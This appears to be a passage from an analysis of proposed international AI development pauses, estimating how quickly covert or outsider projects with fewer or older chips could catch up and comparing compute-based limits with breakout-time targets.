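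With Ascend 910Cs, the project would draw about as much power as the world's largest AI data centre did in November 2026. With any of these chips, it could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, nearly three times Grok 4's training compute.

The AI Futures Project nonetheless expects such a project to progress slowly. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's modellers said that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The modeller estimated a chance of around 10% that it would reach AI at the level of top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing, and a chance of about 50% that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

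These numbers depend on Plan A's choice to have legal companies advance mainly by adding computing power while it holds back research on training methods, because better methods leak to secret projects and chips don't. This makes a shortage of chips matter more for outsiders, most of all for one that had to build its own chips on older nodes. The 10% is a judgement, and the AI Futures Project says members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects.

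### Overtaking a frozen leader

If an agreement completely stopped the leaders' progress, an outsider would only have to reach their existing level. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China both paused but didn't stop anyone else, they think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

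The outsider's catch-up time can be calculated in the same way as the time better methods take to offset an older-node penalty, with the leader's advantage in computing power replacing the penalty. The next table is based on the threefold yearly gain, the lower estimate of 30%, and the assumption that the outsider never gets more chips.

| Outsider's computing power | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 30% a year |
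|---|---|---|
| 1/5 of the leader's | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 1/30 of the leader's | 3 years | 13 years |
| 1/400 of the leader's | 5.5 years | 23 years |

An outsider that also doubled its stock of chips every year would cut the delay from 13 years to less than four. At the slower rate, an older-node penalty of a factor of 2.3 adds about three years to the delay.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether an isolated country with few chips can keep finding better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many needed less computing power than various caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement took the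 opposite view, estimating that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale. If that is right, the slower column is the better guide.

MIRI's proposal relies on members forbidding their citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI's team expects that a rogue state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But it says that few people can advance frontier AI, so an outside country could gain a lot by recruiting some of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people.

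Plan A addresses this by letting legal models improve until the mid-2030s, when the two governments pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden 1.5% of computing power could produce a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason not to wait too long. The calculation above gives a similar period, 13 years, for an outsider with a thirtieth of the leader's computing power and slowly improving methods.

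Some critics think chips are the wrong thing to count. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Older nodes would then be no obstacle. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the modeller quoted earlier addressed a related worry, that a covert project might rush to develop a brain-like design. The modeller thought such leaps were rare and took people's long failure to find one as evidence that finding one is hard. That track record is a reasonable guide for a few years but a weaker one for an agreement meant to last decades.

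### Computing power for research and use

These comparisons treat one large training run as the main obstacle. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few GPUs can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training does little to contain it. A model that could do AI research would be an especially large problem, because simply running it could speed up progress.

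Older chips are better suited to running models than to training them, as the 910C's results showed, and MIRI's cluster limit would not prevent developers from running models on them. The best open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. The 16 H100s allowed under the limit have 1.3 terabytes of memory, while the 51 A100s that count as equal to them have at least 2 terabytes. An older cluster can therefore hold a larger model than a newer one under the same limit. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, though the aim is to prevent training across many small sites.

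An outsider with barely enough computing power to finish one frontier training run has little left for experiments or for running many copies of the model. The older-node penalty applies to all of that work as well as to the final run.

A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* thought that even the hidden stock would be enough. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain does about 1,000 trillion operations a second, roughly the same as an H100. The supplement's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then match at least 1.5 million brains. That is what the hardware might do with software as efficient as a brain, which nobody has yet written.

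### Limits based on breakout time

Negotiators could start from breakout time rather than a number of FLOP or chips. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to break the rules. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

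Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may leave too little breakout time because it lets AI chips continue to exist. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the country already knows how to train it.

| What the country still has | Time to get 186,000 H100e | Time including a 90-day run |
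|---|---|---|
| Enough chips in monitored data centres | none | 3 months |
| No chips, but factories with Huawei's 2026 output | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| No chips, and factories with a tenth of that output | 25 months | 28 months |
| Neither chips nor factories | a decade or more | a decade or more |

The second row is optimistic for the country, because part of Huawei's output depends on stockpiled foreign memory. Even so, removing the chips but leaving a large older-node industry in place would add only a few months to breakout time. The penalty for using older nodes lengthens breakout time mainly when a country has to make new chips and has little capacity to make them.

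One proposal would aim for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that if the estimate were three times too long, governments would still have eight months to a year. Supporters argue that this target accounts for everything that brings danger closer. Governments could permit stronger models if countries kept fewer chips, and tighten the limits if somebody published a better training method. But breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. A stronger model can help to build its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more, so the last steps in AI may go much faster than the earlier ones.

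Plan A would leave a short breakout time because it lets the world's stock of chips grow while barring companies from using them for certain kinds of research. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this stock "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it if the agreement failed. Supporters of a compute-centred alternative would restrict the supply of chips instead, and one of them thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting supply would also make any hidden stock more important. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 0.05% of the computing power in Plan A's 2029, but it could be the largest cluster in the world if the rest had been dismantled.
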